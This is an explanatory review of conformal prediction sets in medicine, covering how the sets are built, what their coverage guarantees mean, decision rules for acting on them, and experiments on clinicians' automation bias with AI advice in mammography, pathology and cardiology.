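# How clinicians use conformal prediction sets: evidence on trust, deference and automation bias

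## Prediction sets, coverage and automation bias

A conformal prediction set is a list of candidate answers that a statistical model gives instead of a single best guess. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the list might include both melanoma and benign mole, while for a clearer photograph it might include only one. The method, conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers to choose which answers to include, so that the list contains the true answer at an average rate someone sets in advance, often 90% or 95%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, which works with almost any model, including the opaque neural networks now common in medical imaging.

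The hope is that a list of possible answers will keep doctors thinking. Doctors who get a single answer from a computer tend to go along with it, sometimes when it is wrong and they would have been right alone. Researchers call this tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself automation bias. Estimates of its size vary widely, partly because the experiments count different things.

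### When the single answer is wrong

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial detector made by Lunit, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers the detector had missed and 14 of its false alarms.

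For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that readers searched these cases slightly less with the AI, at 0.44 fixations per second against 0.47 unaided. This small change probably can't explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

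The AI's false alarms did not worsen readers' performance. On the cases where it had raised one, specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper in *Radiology*, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three marks on the images. So these readers overruled the AI more readily when it wrongly marked a region than when it failed to mark one. The study is small, though, and the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, far more often than in a clinic. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little prior experience with such software.

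Pathologists appeared to defer to the AI less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this percentage because a DNA test on too little tumour can give a false negative. Everyone judged 20 images alone and the same 20 again at least two weeks later, this time with estimates from a working cell-detection model. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 had been right the first time but were wrong the second time, when the AI was also wrong, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. Another 29 went from wrong to right after correct AI advice.

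By that measure, the switches did slightly more harm than good. But the average distance from the true percentage was smaller with AI, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Both can be true because many estimates can move a little closer to the true percentage while a few cross the threshold in the wrong direction.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had started out wrong. Automation bias in this sense could not have occurred in those cases, so the rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. However, a pathologist who repeats an estimate weeks later will sometimes land on the other side of 25% even without AI, and this variation may account for some of the 38.

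Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to influence their later judgements. They modelled each final estimate as a blend of the pathologist's own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Giving advice some weight is sensible, because the average of two independent guesses is usually more accurate than either one. But the AI's estimate still influenced pathologists when it was poor, though less strongly, which is harder to defend. Time pressure left the number of harmful switches unchanged (19 of 280 in each condition) but increased the average error of those final estimates from 19.4 points to 27.8.

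In an older experiment with far more alarming results, Thomas Dratsch, of University Hospital Cologne, and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggested categories that were presented as AI output but prepared by the researchers, a design known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, of whom there were only five, the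 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it occurs in a screening service, because the percentages compare different mammograms and nobody's care depended on the answers.

Clinicians seem to accept plausible-looking errors at a rate somewhere in between. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* summarises a Milan study in which researchers shifted some of an AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six participating radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before deciding, and revised towards it in 61 of 180 when they saw it only after a first reading.

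AI support can still help on average. Sánchez cites a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. An eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), also found that with AI, radiologists detected cancer better and concentrated their gaze on the suspicious areas.

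Not all clinicians defer to incorrect AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30. Second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI as one from a colleague, which suggests that clinicians also defer to confident human advisers.

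One safeguard Dratsch proposed was showing users how confident the system is in each output. The length of a prediction set gives users similar information.

### Building a prediction set

Take a model that looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and divides a total probability of 1 among three labels: benign mole, melanoma and benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). A probability of 0.90 from a neural network need not mean that the network is right nine times in ten. Conformal prediction therefore checks the model against a calibration set, a collection of past cases that played no part in training and whose true diagnoses are known. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, runs as follows in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

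1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. This is the case's score. If the model gave the true diagnosis 0.80, the score is 0.20; if it gave 0.10, the score is 0.90. High scores mark bad misses.
2. Choose a tolerable error rate, α. With n calibration cases, sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off. The half-brackets mean "round up".
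3. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability for every label, and put on the list each label whose result is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose a clinic has 19 calibration cases and wants the list to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, so α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, and the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

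The model gives one patient's photograph probabilities of 0.90 for mole, 0.07 for melanoma and 0.03 for keratosis. The scores are 0.10, 0.93 and 0.97, so only mole enters the set. A set with one label is called a singleton. For a second photograph, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The scores are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, all below the cut-off, so the clinician sees all three labels. Set size, the number of labels, therefore grows as the model becomes less sure. A top-k list instead holds the model's k most likely labels, with the same k however hard the case.

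The cut-off is the 18th of the 19 scores, although 90% of 19 is about 17, because the new patient's score has to be counted too, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Ranking the new patient's score for the true, still unknown diagnosis together with the 19 old scores gives 20 places. If the new patient comes from the same source as the old patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of them. The chance that it takes one of the first 18, and so falls at or below the cut-off, is 18/20, or 90%. With the 17th score as the cut-off, the chance would be 85%.

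The coverage argument does not depend on how good the model is, which is why *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, can describe the method as needing no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. A bad model keeps the coverage but produces long lists. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would give valid coverage. The lists would then be random collections of labels, long enough to include the truth at the required rate but useless.

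The remaining assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case in any way would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. In practice, past and new patients must come from the same source. The assumption fails if a clinic calibrates on its own referrals and then starts accepting phone photographs from the public, or if its patient mix drifts over the years. It doesn't apply to the model's original training data, which may come from another hospital or country, provided the calibration cases resemble future patients.

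For a quantity such as the tumour cell percentage, the method gives a prediction interval, which is a range of values instead of a list of labels. One common version uses a model that predicts a low and a high value for each case. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside that range, and it is negative when the value falls inside. The cut-off comes from the sorted scores as before, and it moves both ends of every new range outwards, or inwards if it is negative. If the model predicts 20% to 40% for a tissue sample and the cut-off is 6 points, the pathologist sees 14% to 46%. A single estimate of 30% would not show that the percentage could be on either side of the 25% threshold for DNA testing.

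### Coverage is an average

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The target is 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates state that, if no scores are tied, the probability that the set contains the true answer is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With α = 0.1, that range is 90% to 95% for 19 calibration cases and 90% to 90.2% for 500.

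Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all patients and over all the calibration sets a clinic might have collected. A clinic has only one calibration set, so its own long-run coverage depends on which cases that set contains, and it varies more when the set is small. With a 90% target and 19 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 6.5 percentage points, so true coverage near 80% would not be surprising. With 500 cases, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points. Small calibration sets also limit how high the target can be. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases, and with fewer, every prediction set includes every label.

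Averaging coverage over patients has larger consequences for medicine, because the average can hide low coverage for a serious disease. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 900 have harmless lesions and 100 have melanoma. The prediction sets include the true diagnosis for 855 of the harmless lesions and 45 of the melanomas. Overall coverage is therefore 90%, which meets the clinic's target, but the sets omit melanoma for 55 of the 100 patients who have it.

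No method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nonetheless describe conformal sets as "personalized", and clinicians can easily misread the coverage figure in the same way. Guaranteeing coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands or skin types, partly addresses this but requires more calibration data. Changing the score can also help. The simple score used above gives the shortest lists on average, but those lists tend to include the true label too rarely for hard groups and more often than necessary for easy ones. An alternative called adaptive prediction sets reduces some of this difference by adding labels, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a cut-off that is also computed from calibration cases.

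### Prediction sets and differential diagnosis

Doctors already work with lists of conditions that fit a patient's findings. They call such a list a differential diagnosis, and they examine and test the patient until one candidate is left. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a telehealth doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin condition. Without a list, the conditions that come to mind in the few minutes available may depend on which cases the doctor has seen lately. A prediction set narrows the doctor's attention to a few possibilities, and a long set may be a reason to gather more evidence before deciding.

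Doctors usually order a differential by likelihood or danger, but a bare prediction set doesn't show which label is more credible, and there is no single best strategy for choosing among the labels. A more serious problem is that the cut-off in the procedure above ignores how harmful a mistake would be. In the first worked example, melanoma had a probability of 0.07 and was left out of the set. Many doctors would keep a 7% chance of melanoma on a differential because missing it could be fatal. A set containing only "benign mole" may then lead a doctor to stop considering other diagnoses, which prediction sets were meant to help prevent.

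### How researchers measure reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe directly. A person may trust an adviser but overrule it on a particular case, or follow advice they don't much trust because nothing better is available.

To measure reliance properly, an experimenter needs the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. The informative cases are mostly those where the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, or the reverse.

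| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance in some studies, left out by others |

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Definitions differ on the last row of the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used a traditional count, which includes that row under over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it on the grounds that the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made. Experiments that never collect a first answer cannot separate out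 these cases, so their over-reliance figures will include people who would have been wrong anyway.

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from the first four rows. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

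Suppose a doctor reads 100 cases. In 20 of them, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the correct answer in 12 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. In another 10, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. The other 70 cases count towards neither measure. A doctor who showed pure deference, giving up her own judgement whether the AI was right or wrong, would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. A doctor who always ignored the AI would score the reverse.

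By these measures, people can be quite reluctant to change their answers. Schemmer and colleagues asked members of the public, recruited online, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received plain AI advice accepted correct advice in only about 30% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in about 72% of the cases where they had been right. It is hard to infer from such work whether clinicians would behave similarly, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited laypeople or crowd workers.

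All these measures assume that the AI gives one answer. With a prediction set, it is natural to count the advice as right if the set contains the true label, but then some cases don't fit the table. Suppose the set contains mole and melanoma, the true label is melanoma, and the doctor answers mole both before and after seeing the set. The advice counts as right and her final answer is wrong, which looks like under-reliance, but she didn't reject the advice, because her answer was also in the set.

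Researchers who study prediction sets therefore often also report an adoption rate, which is how often a person's final answer lies inside the set. The closest measure for single answers is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. Adoption rates should be interpreted alongside set size. If a set contains all three possible skin diagnoses, choosing any of them counts as adoption, even if the clinician never looked at the set. A high rate is informative when the sets are small. At 90% coverage, about one set in ten will omit the correct answer, and a high adoption rate on those sets is a warning sign of automation bias.

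## What theory says a decision maker can do with a set

A doctor who knows that a patient has a 60% chance of one disease and a 40% chance of another can weigh each treatment's harms and benefits by those probabilities and choose the treatment with the best average result. A prediction set that lists the two diseases doesn't allow this calculation, because it doesn't show how likely each one is. Hullman and colleagues conclude that, for someone who wants the best average result, the best way to use a set depends on what else that person knows.

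In statistical decision theory, a decision problem has possible states of the world (here, the diagnoses), possible actions, and a loss for each combination, such as the harm of sending home a patient with melanoma. An ideal Bayesian starts with a probability for each diagnosis, called the prior, and updates it on the evidence. They then take the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by the updated probabilities, and nobody with the same evidence can do better on average.

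An ideal Bayesian who knew exactly how often each kind of photograph goes with each diagnosis would learn nothing from a prediction set, since the model computes the set from the photograph. Prediction sets can only help people whose knowledge of that relationship is incomplete, which presumably includes every real doctor.

### Strategies for using a set

In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a patient has one of three diseases, with prior probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. The prediction set is {B, C}, and coverage is 95%.

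Someone who had seen many earlier sets together with the true diagnoses could estimate the probability of each disease by counting. For example, if 200 of 1,000 past patients had the set {B, C}, and 50 of them turned out to have A, 50 had B and 100 had C, the updated probabilities would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. C would then be the most likely disease, although it was the rarest to begin with. Overall coverage would still be 95% if the sets for the other 800 patients all included the true diagnosis. This person would not use the coverage figure, because the counts already contain all the relevant information. But few doctors could collect such counts, because eight possible diagnoses give 255 non-empty sets, and many would appear too rarely to learn from.

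A more realistic doctor forms an opinion first and then checks whether it is on the list. Hullman and colleagues model this by dividing 95% of the probability among the diseases in the set, in proportion to their priors, and giving the other 5% to those outside it. B's prior was twice C's, so B gets two-thirds of 0.95, or about 0.63, and C gets about 0.32. A, which is outside the set, gets 0.05.

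For a doctor who had favoured A, this is a drop from 50% to 5%, which coverage doesn't justify. The calculation assumes that this particular set has a 95% chance of containing the right disease, but in the counts above A had a 25% chance. It also assumes that the possible sets never overlap, although the same disease can appear in many of them. Hullman and colleagues include the strategy because people might plausibly use it, but they don't recommend it. In a variant, people also give some probability to diseases outside the set that resemble those in it.

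Other people may treat the members of the set as equally likely, which gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each and A zero. This ignores both the doctor's prior knowledge and the 5% chance that the set leaves out the right answer. We would expect this from people who round a high probability up to certainty.

A set may also save effort, because a doctor who considers only two diseases can look harder for signs of each. The danger is that she never looks for signs of a disease the set left out.

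The last strategy, guarding against the worst case, concerns what to do for the patient and needs no probabilities. For each possible action, the doctor finds the disease in the set that would lead to the worst result. She then takes the action whose worst result is least bad.

Suppose A is an infection, and B and C are inflammatory diseases, each with its own drug. A broad drug that suppresses the immune system works moderately well against both B and C but could kill a patient with an infection. The doctor can also order a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis but delays treatment. The first three columns of numbers are invented losses, and the others are the actions' scores under each strategy, with lower numbers being better throughout.

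| Action | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Expected loss, checking own answer | Expected loss, equal division | Worst loss in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for B | 30 | 0 | 10 | 4.7 | 5 | 10 |
| Drug for C | 30 | 8 | 0 | 6.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Broad drug | 100 | 6 | 6 | 10.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Biopsy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Three doctors who have the same set and agree on the losses choose different drugs. The doctor who checks her own answer against the set gives the drug for B, the one who divides probability equally gives the drug for C, and the one who guards against the worst case gives the broad drug.

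### When the worst-case rule is the best one

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that the worst-case rule is optimal for a certain kind of cautious person who knows only the set and its coverage. With 95% coverage, this person wants the lowest loss that she can be 95% sure of not exceeding, which corresponds to value at risk in finance. The result holds for any coverage above 50%.

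The broad drug has a loss of 6 for both diseases in the set, and sets contain the true disease at least 95% of the time. Someone who always follows the rule will therefore do at least as well as the worst case in the set for at least 95% of patients. The drug for B might do much better, but coverage alone doesn't rule out that every patient with this set has C, in which case the drug for B has a loss of 10.

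Whether a set is enough depends on the user's goal. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that a person who minimises expected loss needs the probability of each state, while a person who wants a 95% guarantee needs only a set. Any set with the right coverage gives a valid guarantee, but only a set chosen with the losses in mind gives the best one. Two doctors who disagree about how bad a missed infection is may therefore need different sets for the same patient.

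Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed a way to build prediction sets for a given table of benefits. They tested it on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. A program chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing, and each combination of diagnosis and action had a benefit score from 0 to 10. No doctors took part. When the program maximised expected benefit using calibrated probabilities, it chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With the new sets and the worst-case rule, that share fell below 10% at a target coverage of 98%, and the average benefit fell by less than 5%.

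The first program's "mistakes" partly reflect the benefit scores, so they are weaker evidence for sets than they seem. For a patient with a 60% chance of a normal X-ray and a 40% chance of COVID-19, the scores give an average benefit of 6.0 for taking no action and 5.6 for further testing. A doctor who would never send such a patient home should object to the scores. Raising the penalty for untreated COVID-19 would also make the expected-benefit program more cautious, without using sets.

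A better argument for sets is that the probabilities may be wrong. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, give the example of a barrier that costs a tenth of the damage a storm would do. A 15% forecast makes the barrier worth deploying, but if the true chance is 5%, it costs twice the damage it can be expected to prevent. Small errors matter most when a probability is close to the point where the best action changes. A conformal set keeps its average coverage even when the probabilities are wrong. Their method also adjusts the sets as outcomes come in, which could suit a clinic whose patients change over time, but they tested it on time series such as electricity prices.

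### What happens when the set is wrong

The cautious decision maker in the proof by Kiyani and colleagues wants to be safe 95% of the time and doesn't care how bad the outcome is the other 5%. In the table above, the broad drug has a loss of 100 for a patient with the infection, but the worst-case rule excludes that loss because A isn't in the set.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out what to do instead if the aim is to keep expected loss low. With coverage of 1 − α, up to α of the probability may sit on the worst disease outside the set, and all the rest may sit on the worst disease inside it. The highest possible expected loss of an action is therefore

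worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the outside loss is larger. For the broad drug, that is 6 + 0.05 × (100 − 6) = 10.7. The drugs for B and C come to 11 and 9.1, and the biopsy stays at 7. The corrected rule chooses the biopsy, as would the doctor with the counts, who knows that A has a 25% chance.

The formula assumes coverage for each kind of patient, which ordinary sets don't guarantee. Wang and Dobriban apply it to ordinary sets anyway and test whether it helps. It made little difference on the same chest X-rays when the losses were derived from the original benefit scores. They then multiplied the losses for the worst mismatches by ten. With these losses, the method of Kiyani and colleagues did much worse as α grew, while the corrected method stayed stable and almost eliminated the critical mistakes.

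Even a set with one harmless diagnosis can be a reason to keep testing if a missed disease carries a large enough loss. Suppose the set contains only "normal" and the losses come from their table with the higher values. Taking no action then has a loss of 0 if the set is right and up to 100 if it is wrong. Further testing has a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and less for a sick one. At 95% coverage, the corrected rule gives 5 for no action and 6 for testing, so the patient goes home. At 90% coverage, it gives 10 and 6, so the patient has another test. Under the worst-case rule, the patient goes home in both cases.

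### Sets built around actions and harms

A policy can also meet an average guarantee when one of its treatments is dangerous. If it is safe for 95% of patients overall, most of the bad outcomes could still be among the few who have surgery. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds sets whose coverage holds separately for each action that the worst-case rule recommends. This is harder than guaranteeing coverage for, say, each age group, because changing the sets also changes which patients get which action. In their chest X-ray test, only their method reached the target for every action.

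Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, address a different gap in the guarantee. A set that contains melanoma and benign mole covers a patient with melanoma, but the patient still comes to harm if the doctor or program then chooses routine follow-up. They therefore add a penalty for harmful actions in patients who are likely to have a severe disease. With advice from five clinicians, they set the losses for a melanoma patient at 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for a dermatology referral, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for an urgent specialist appointment.

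On chest X-rays, the penalty cut the share of abnormal cases in which the program took no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss in the model rose from 0.39 to 1.18 because more patients received precautions they didn't need. Always taking the safest action would have produced an average loss of 2.94.

Their skin results show how little data there is on rare diseases. The program made no serious errors among 42 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, but with so few patients the true error rate could still be about 7%. Correcting for the many candidate policies tested raised the upper limit to 21.6%, so Li and Yu refused to certify that the rate was below 5%.

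Such sets can be too long to help doctors much. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the sets averaged 3.4 of the four possible labels, compared with 3.3 for the earlier method. Li and Yu's sets for skin conditions averaged 6.2 of eight labels. A program can instantly find the worst case among six diseases, but a list of six out of eight hardly narrows a doctor's differential. It may be better to show the doctor the recommended action rather than the set. None of these papers tested that, because a program made the decisions in all of them.

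All the rules so far also assume that the action doesn't change what is being predicted. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since the patient has the disease whatever the doctor does, but not for an outcome such as whether a tumour shrinks. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, extend the worst-case rule by giving each treatment its own set of possible outcomes. Coverage must then hold for the outcome of the treatment that the rule picks. Giving each treatment's set 95% coverage on its own doesn't guarantee this, because a rule that picks the treatment with the most favourable set may tend to pick one whose set wrongly omits a bad outcome. They tested the method in simulations and on data from an email marketing campaign.

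### What coverage implies for deference

Real doctors may follow none of these strategies consistently. But whatever they do, there are only two ways to reach the right diagnosis. Either the set contains the true label and the doctor chooses it, or the set omits the true label and the doctor goes outside the set to find it. So

accuracy = coverage × (share correct when the set contains the truth) + (1 − coverage) × (share correct when it doesn't).

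Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and the sets have 95% coverage, so they contain the true diagnosis for 950 patients. Without the sets, she would correctly diagnose 720 of those 950 and 30 of the other 50, for an accuracy of 75%. With the sets, she correctly diagnoses 800 of the 950 but only 5 of the 50, and her accuracy rises to 80.5%. But at least 25 patients whom she would have diagnosed correctly without the sets now get a wrong diagnosis. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy would not show this harm.

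A doctor who always chooses from the set gets all 50 of those patients wrong, so her accuracy cannot exceed 95%. Some systems forbid answers outside the set, which imposes this limit on everyone. The limit may matter little for a doctor who is right 75% of the time alone, but always choosing from the set would make a doctor who is right 97% of the time less accurate.

The misses may also be concentrated where doctors are least likely to notice them. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 sets are singletons. Coverage of 95% means 50 misses, but it doesn't determine how they are divided between short and long sets. The share of singletons that are wrong could be anywhere from zero, if all 50 misses are among the 300 longer sets, to about 7% (50 of 700), if all are among the singletons. A doctor who sees one label and "95% coverage" can't tell where in that range she is, and seeing a single label would encourage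 her to stop checking.

With only two possible diagnoses, such as cancer or no cancer, the 7% is the actual error rate among singletons rather than the highest possible one, provided the procedure never produces empty sets. A set with both diagnoses can't be wrong, so every miss must be a singleton. The error rate among singletons is therefore α divided by the share of sets that are singletons, and it rises as singletons become rarer. If only 200 of the 1,000 sets had one label, 50 of those 200, or 25%, would be wrong, and the system would still have 95% coverage.

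Deference can still be rational. If 7% of singletons are wrong and a doctor alone would be wrong in 15% of the same cases, she makes fewer errors by accepting them all than by ignoring them. She can do better still if she knows something the model doesn't, such as that a mole has doubled in size since the spring. With 650 correct singletons for every 50 wrong ones, the odds are 13 to 1 that the label is correct. For the label to be more likely wrong than right, she would need a finding more than 13 times as common among patients with wrong singletons as among those with correct ones. Much weaker evidence would justify a biopsy, because missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

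### Predictions for experiments

Hullman and colleagues suggest comparing how people perform with how they would perform under each strategy. They argue that this is more useful than searching for the coverage level with the best results, because the best level in one experiment may not carry over to another task. The strategies and the arithmetic above lead to predictions that differ enough to test:

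- People who check their own answer against the set should mostly change it when it isn't there. If it is there, the length of the set should make little difference.
- People who treat the members as equally likely should be right about half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three, in cases where the set contains the truth. Specialists who do much better than that are adding their own knowledge.
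- People who learn from experience which member of a set tends to be the true one should improve over the course of an experiment, but only if they find out the correct diagnoses.
- People who guard against the worst case should become more cautious when a dangerous disease joins the set, even if they think it unlikely. An experiment that scores diagnoses only as right or wrong can't detect this, because every answer from a set of two or more has the same worst case. The participants need to choose treatments or tests.
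- Sets should do less to reduce automation bias on singletons than on longer sets, because a singleton looks much like an ordinary single answer from an AI. It might even make the bias worse, since people who have seen longer sets may take a single label as a sign that the model is sure.

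## Experiments that gave doctors several candidate diagnoses

The most direct test of whether doctors do better with a prediction set than with a single answer comes from cardiology. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had 62 cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis with each ECG, while the other saw a set of possible diagnoses. ECGs suit this comparison because different heart conditions can produce overlapping patterns, so a careful reader often ends up with more than one candidate.

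The experiment was a Wizard-of-Oz study, so the supposed AI advice came from the researchers. They also tested the effect of adding written explanations to the advice. Carreiro (2024) appears to describe the same experiment in *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*, a set of slides from the research institute Fraunhofer Portugal. According to the slides, the cardiologists worked at several Portuguese institutions, and human experts wrote the explanations.

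Folgado and colleagues found that cardiologists who saw prediction sets were more accurate, particularly in complex cases (Cohen's d = 0.53) and if they had less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Case-specific explanations improved accuracy further (d = 0.62), though according to Carreiro's slides they helped only in the more complex cases.

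By the usual rule of thumb, these are medium-sized effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist in the set group would outscore about 70% of the single-answer group. The number of extra correct diagnoses depends on how much the scores vary, and the paper's abstract gives no percentages. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the set group would read about five more complex ECGs correctly per 100, and if it were 20 points, about eleven more.

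The estimates are also imprecise. With 31 cardiologists in each group and one score per cardiologist, the 95% confidence interval around 0.53 would run from about 0.02 to 1.04, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

Less experienced cardiologists may have gained more because they know less, so a set more often reminds them of a condition they hadn't considered. Or they may defer more, which raises accuracy as long as the advice is good. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, because a deferential doctor will also follow the set when it is wrong.

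### Prepared advice and real conformal sets

Researchers running a Wizard-of-Oz study can choose how often the set contains the correct diagnosis, how many diagnoses it lists and which wrong ones appear with the right one. They have much less control with a conformal procedure, because the model, the score, the calibration cases and the target coverage determine the sets. Some sets will be inconveniently long, and some will include a diagnosis that any cardiologist would immediately dismiss. The sets will omit the correct diagnosis in cases that the model gets badly wrong, which may or may not be the cases that doctors get wrong.

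Folgado and colleagues tested the format of a prediction set, not the conformal guarantee. Their results suggest that cardiologists can make good use of several candidate diagnoses, but do not show how well they would do with the sets a particular model produces at 90% coverage.

Comparing sets with single answers can also be unfair, because the set group may get better advice. Suppose researchers prepare advice for 20 ECGs, and the single answer is right for 14 of them. If they add alternatives and the set contains the right diagnosis for 18, the set group has better advice in four cases, which will account for some of its higher accuracy. Real conformal sets have the same advantage, since they usually contain the right diagnosis more often than the model's top label is right. However, the size of this advantage depends on the model in a clinic and on the researchers in a Wizard-of-Oz study.

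The published effect sizes also combine cases where the set contained the true diagnosis with any where it didn't, so they can't show whether the sets reduced or increased automation bias.

The only published experiment that showed clinicians the output of a real conformal procedure appears to be a pilot with two participants. There is better evidence from the general public, including a pre-registered trial in which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that conformal sets made people more accurate (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a clear account of how conformal sets affect human decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

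Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, ran this pilot with chest X-rays. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so there is no single true label for a set to cover. They therefore used conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average share of a patient's true findings that the list omits. If an X-ray shows four findings and the list includes three of them, the omitted share is 25%. The procedure lowers the probability threshold for listing a finding until the average omitted share on the calibration images, with a small correction for the new patient, is no higher than the chosen limit.

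A second model, Google's MedGemma, then wrote arguments for and against each finding on the list. Banerjee and colleagues hoped these arguments would stop clinicians from accepting the list uncritically.

The lists were poor. The researchers set the limit on missed findings at 45%, and on 500 test images the lists left out an average of 43% of the true findings while including about half of the 14 possible labels. Reducing the missed share to about 9% on the calibration images would have required lists averaging 11.6 of the 14 labels, which would give a radiologist very little information. Reviewers also could not restore a finding that the procedure had excluded, so even a perfect reader would have missed the same 43%.

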